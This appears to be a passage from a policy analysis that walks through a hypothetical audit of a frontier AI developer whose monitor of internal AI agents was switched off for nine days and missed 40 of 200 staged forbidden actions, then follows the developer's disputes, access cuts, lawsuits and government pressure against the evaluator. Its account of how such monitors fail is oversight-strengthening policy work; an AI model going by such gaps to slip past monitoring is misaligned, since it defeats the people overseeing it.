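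Suppose a country has adopted the common fund, arbitration, safe harbours and a duty to publish. The fund assigns a 12-person evaluator to a frontier developer that has publicly promised to monitor every AI agent it uses internally. In the fifth week an engineer mentions a gap in the monitoring, and the evaluator confirms from the logs that the monitor was off for nine days. The evaluator also stages 200 forbidden actions with the monitor running, and the monitor misses 40.

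**The developer disputes the finding**, saying that the staged actions were unrealistic. The second-opinion panel repeats the test, funded by the protected reserve, with actions that both sides accept as realistic. If the monitor misses 38 of these, the finding stands. If it misses only two, the evaluator should revise its claim about the monitor's accuracy, though the nine-day gap remains. The panel works well in this case, provided that it can get access.

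**The developer cuts access.** The evaluator shows the arbitrator its original plan, which listed the monitor and its logs. It also alerts the board, which could order managers to restore access. Suppose the board does nothing, the developer releases the model in the second week, and the arbitrator rules for the evaluator after three weeks. None of the adopted safeguards would have prevented the release, but a rule that suspended releases while a developer refused access would have. An insurer might also have threatened to withdraw cover.

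The evaluator may also have lost its evidence, because its notes are on the developer's laptops. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds such material. Escrow would have preserved the notes, so the evaluator could report the nine-day gap and mark the questions it could not finish as "insufficient evidence".

**The developer threatens to sue.** Its lawyers demand $20 million for breach of confidentiality. The safe harbour gives the evaluator a good defence, and the fund protects its income from future assessments, but the evaluator can still run out of money in court unless someone covers its legal costs. The engineer is in a worse position because the developer can work out who mentioned the gap and dismiss her, and a safe harbour written for evaluators does not protect her. She would need a law that covers employees who answer an evaluator's questions.

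**The government asks for silence.** An official telephones the evaluator and asks it not to publish its report, saying it would help a foreign rival. Because this is only a request, the evaluator has no formal order to challenge in court. But the government appoints the people who license the evaluator and run the fund. Fixed terms would make it safer for them to refuse to punish the evaluator. The duty to publish helps only if the law applies it to private evaluators as well as government centres. A fingerprint of the report deposited abroad could later reveal any change to the text.

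The government could instead classify the finding. The evaluator's staff might then face prosecution for publishing it, and neither the fund nor the safe harbour would protect them. At best, the duty to publish would force the government to admit publicly that it had withheld part of the report and to show the report to a legislative committee. The public still would not learn that the monitor had been off for nine days.
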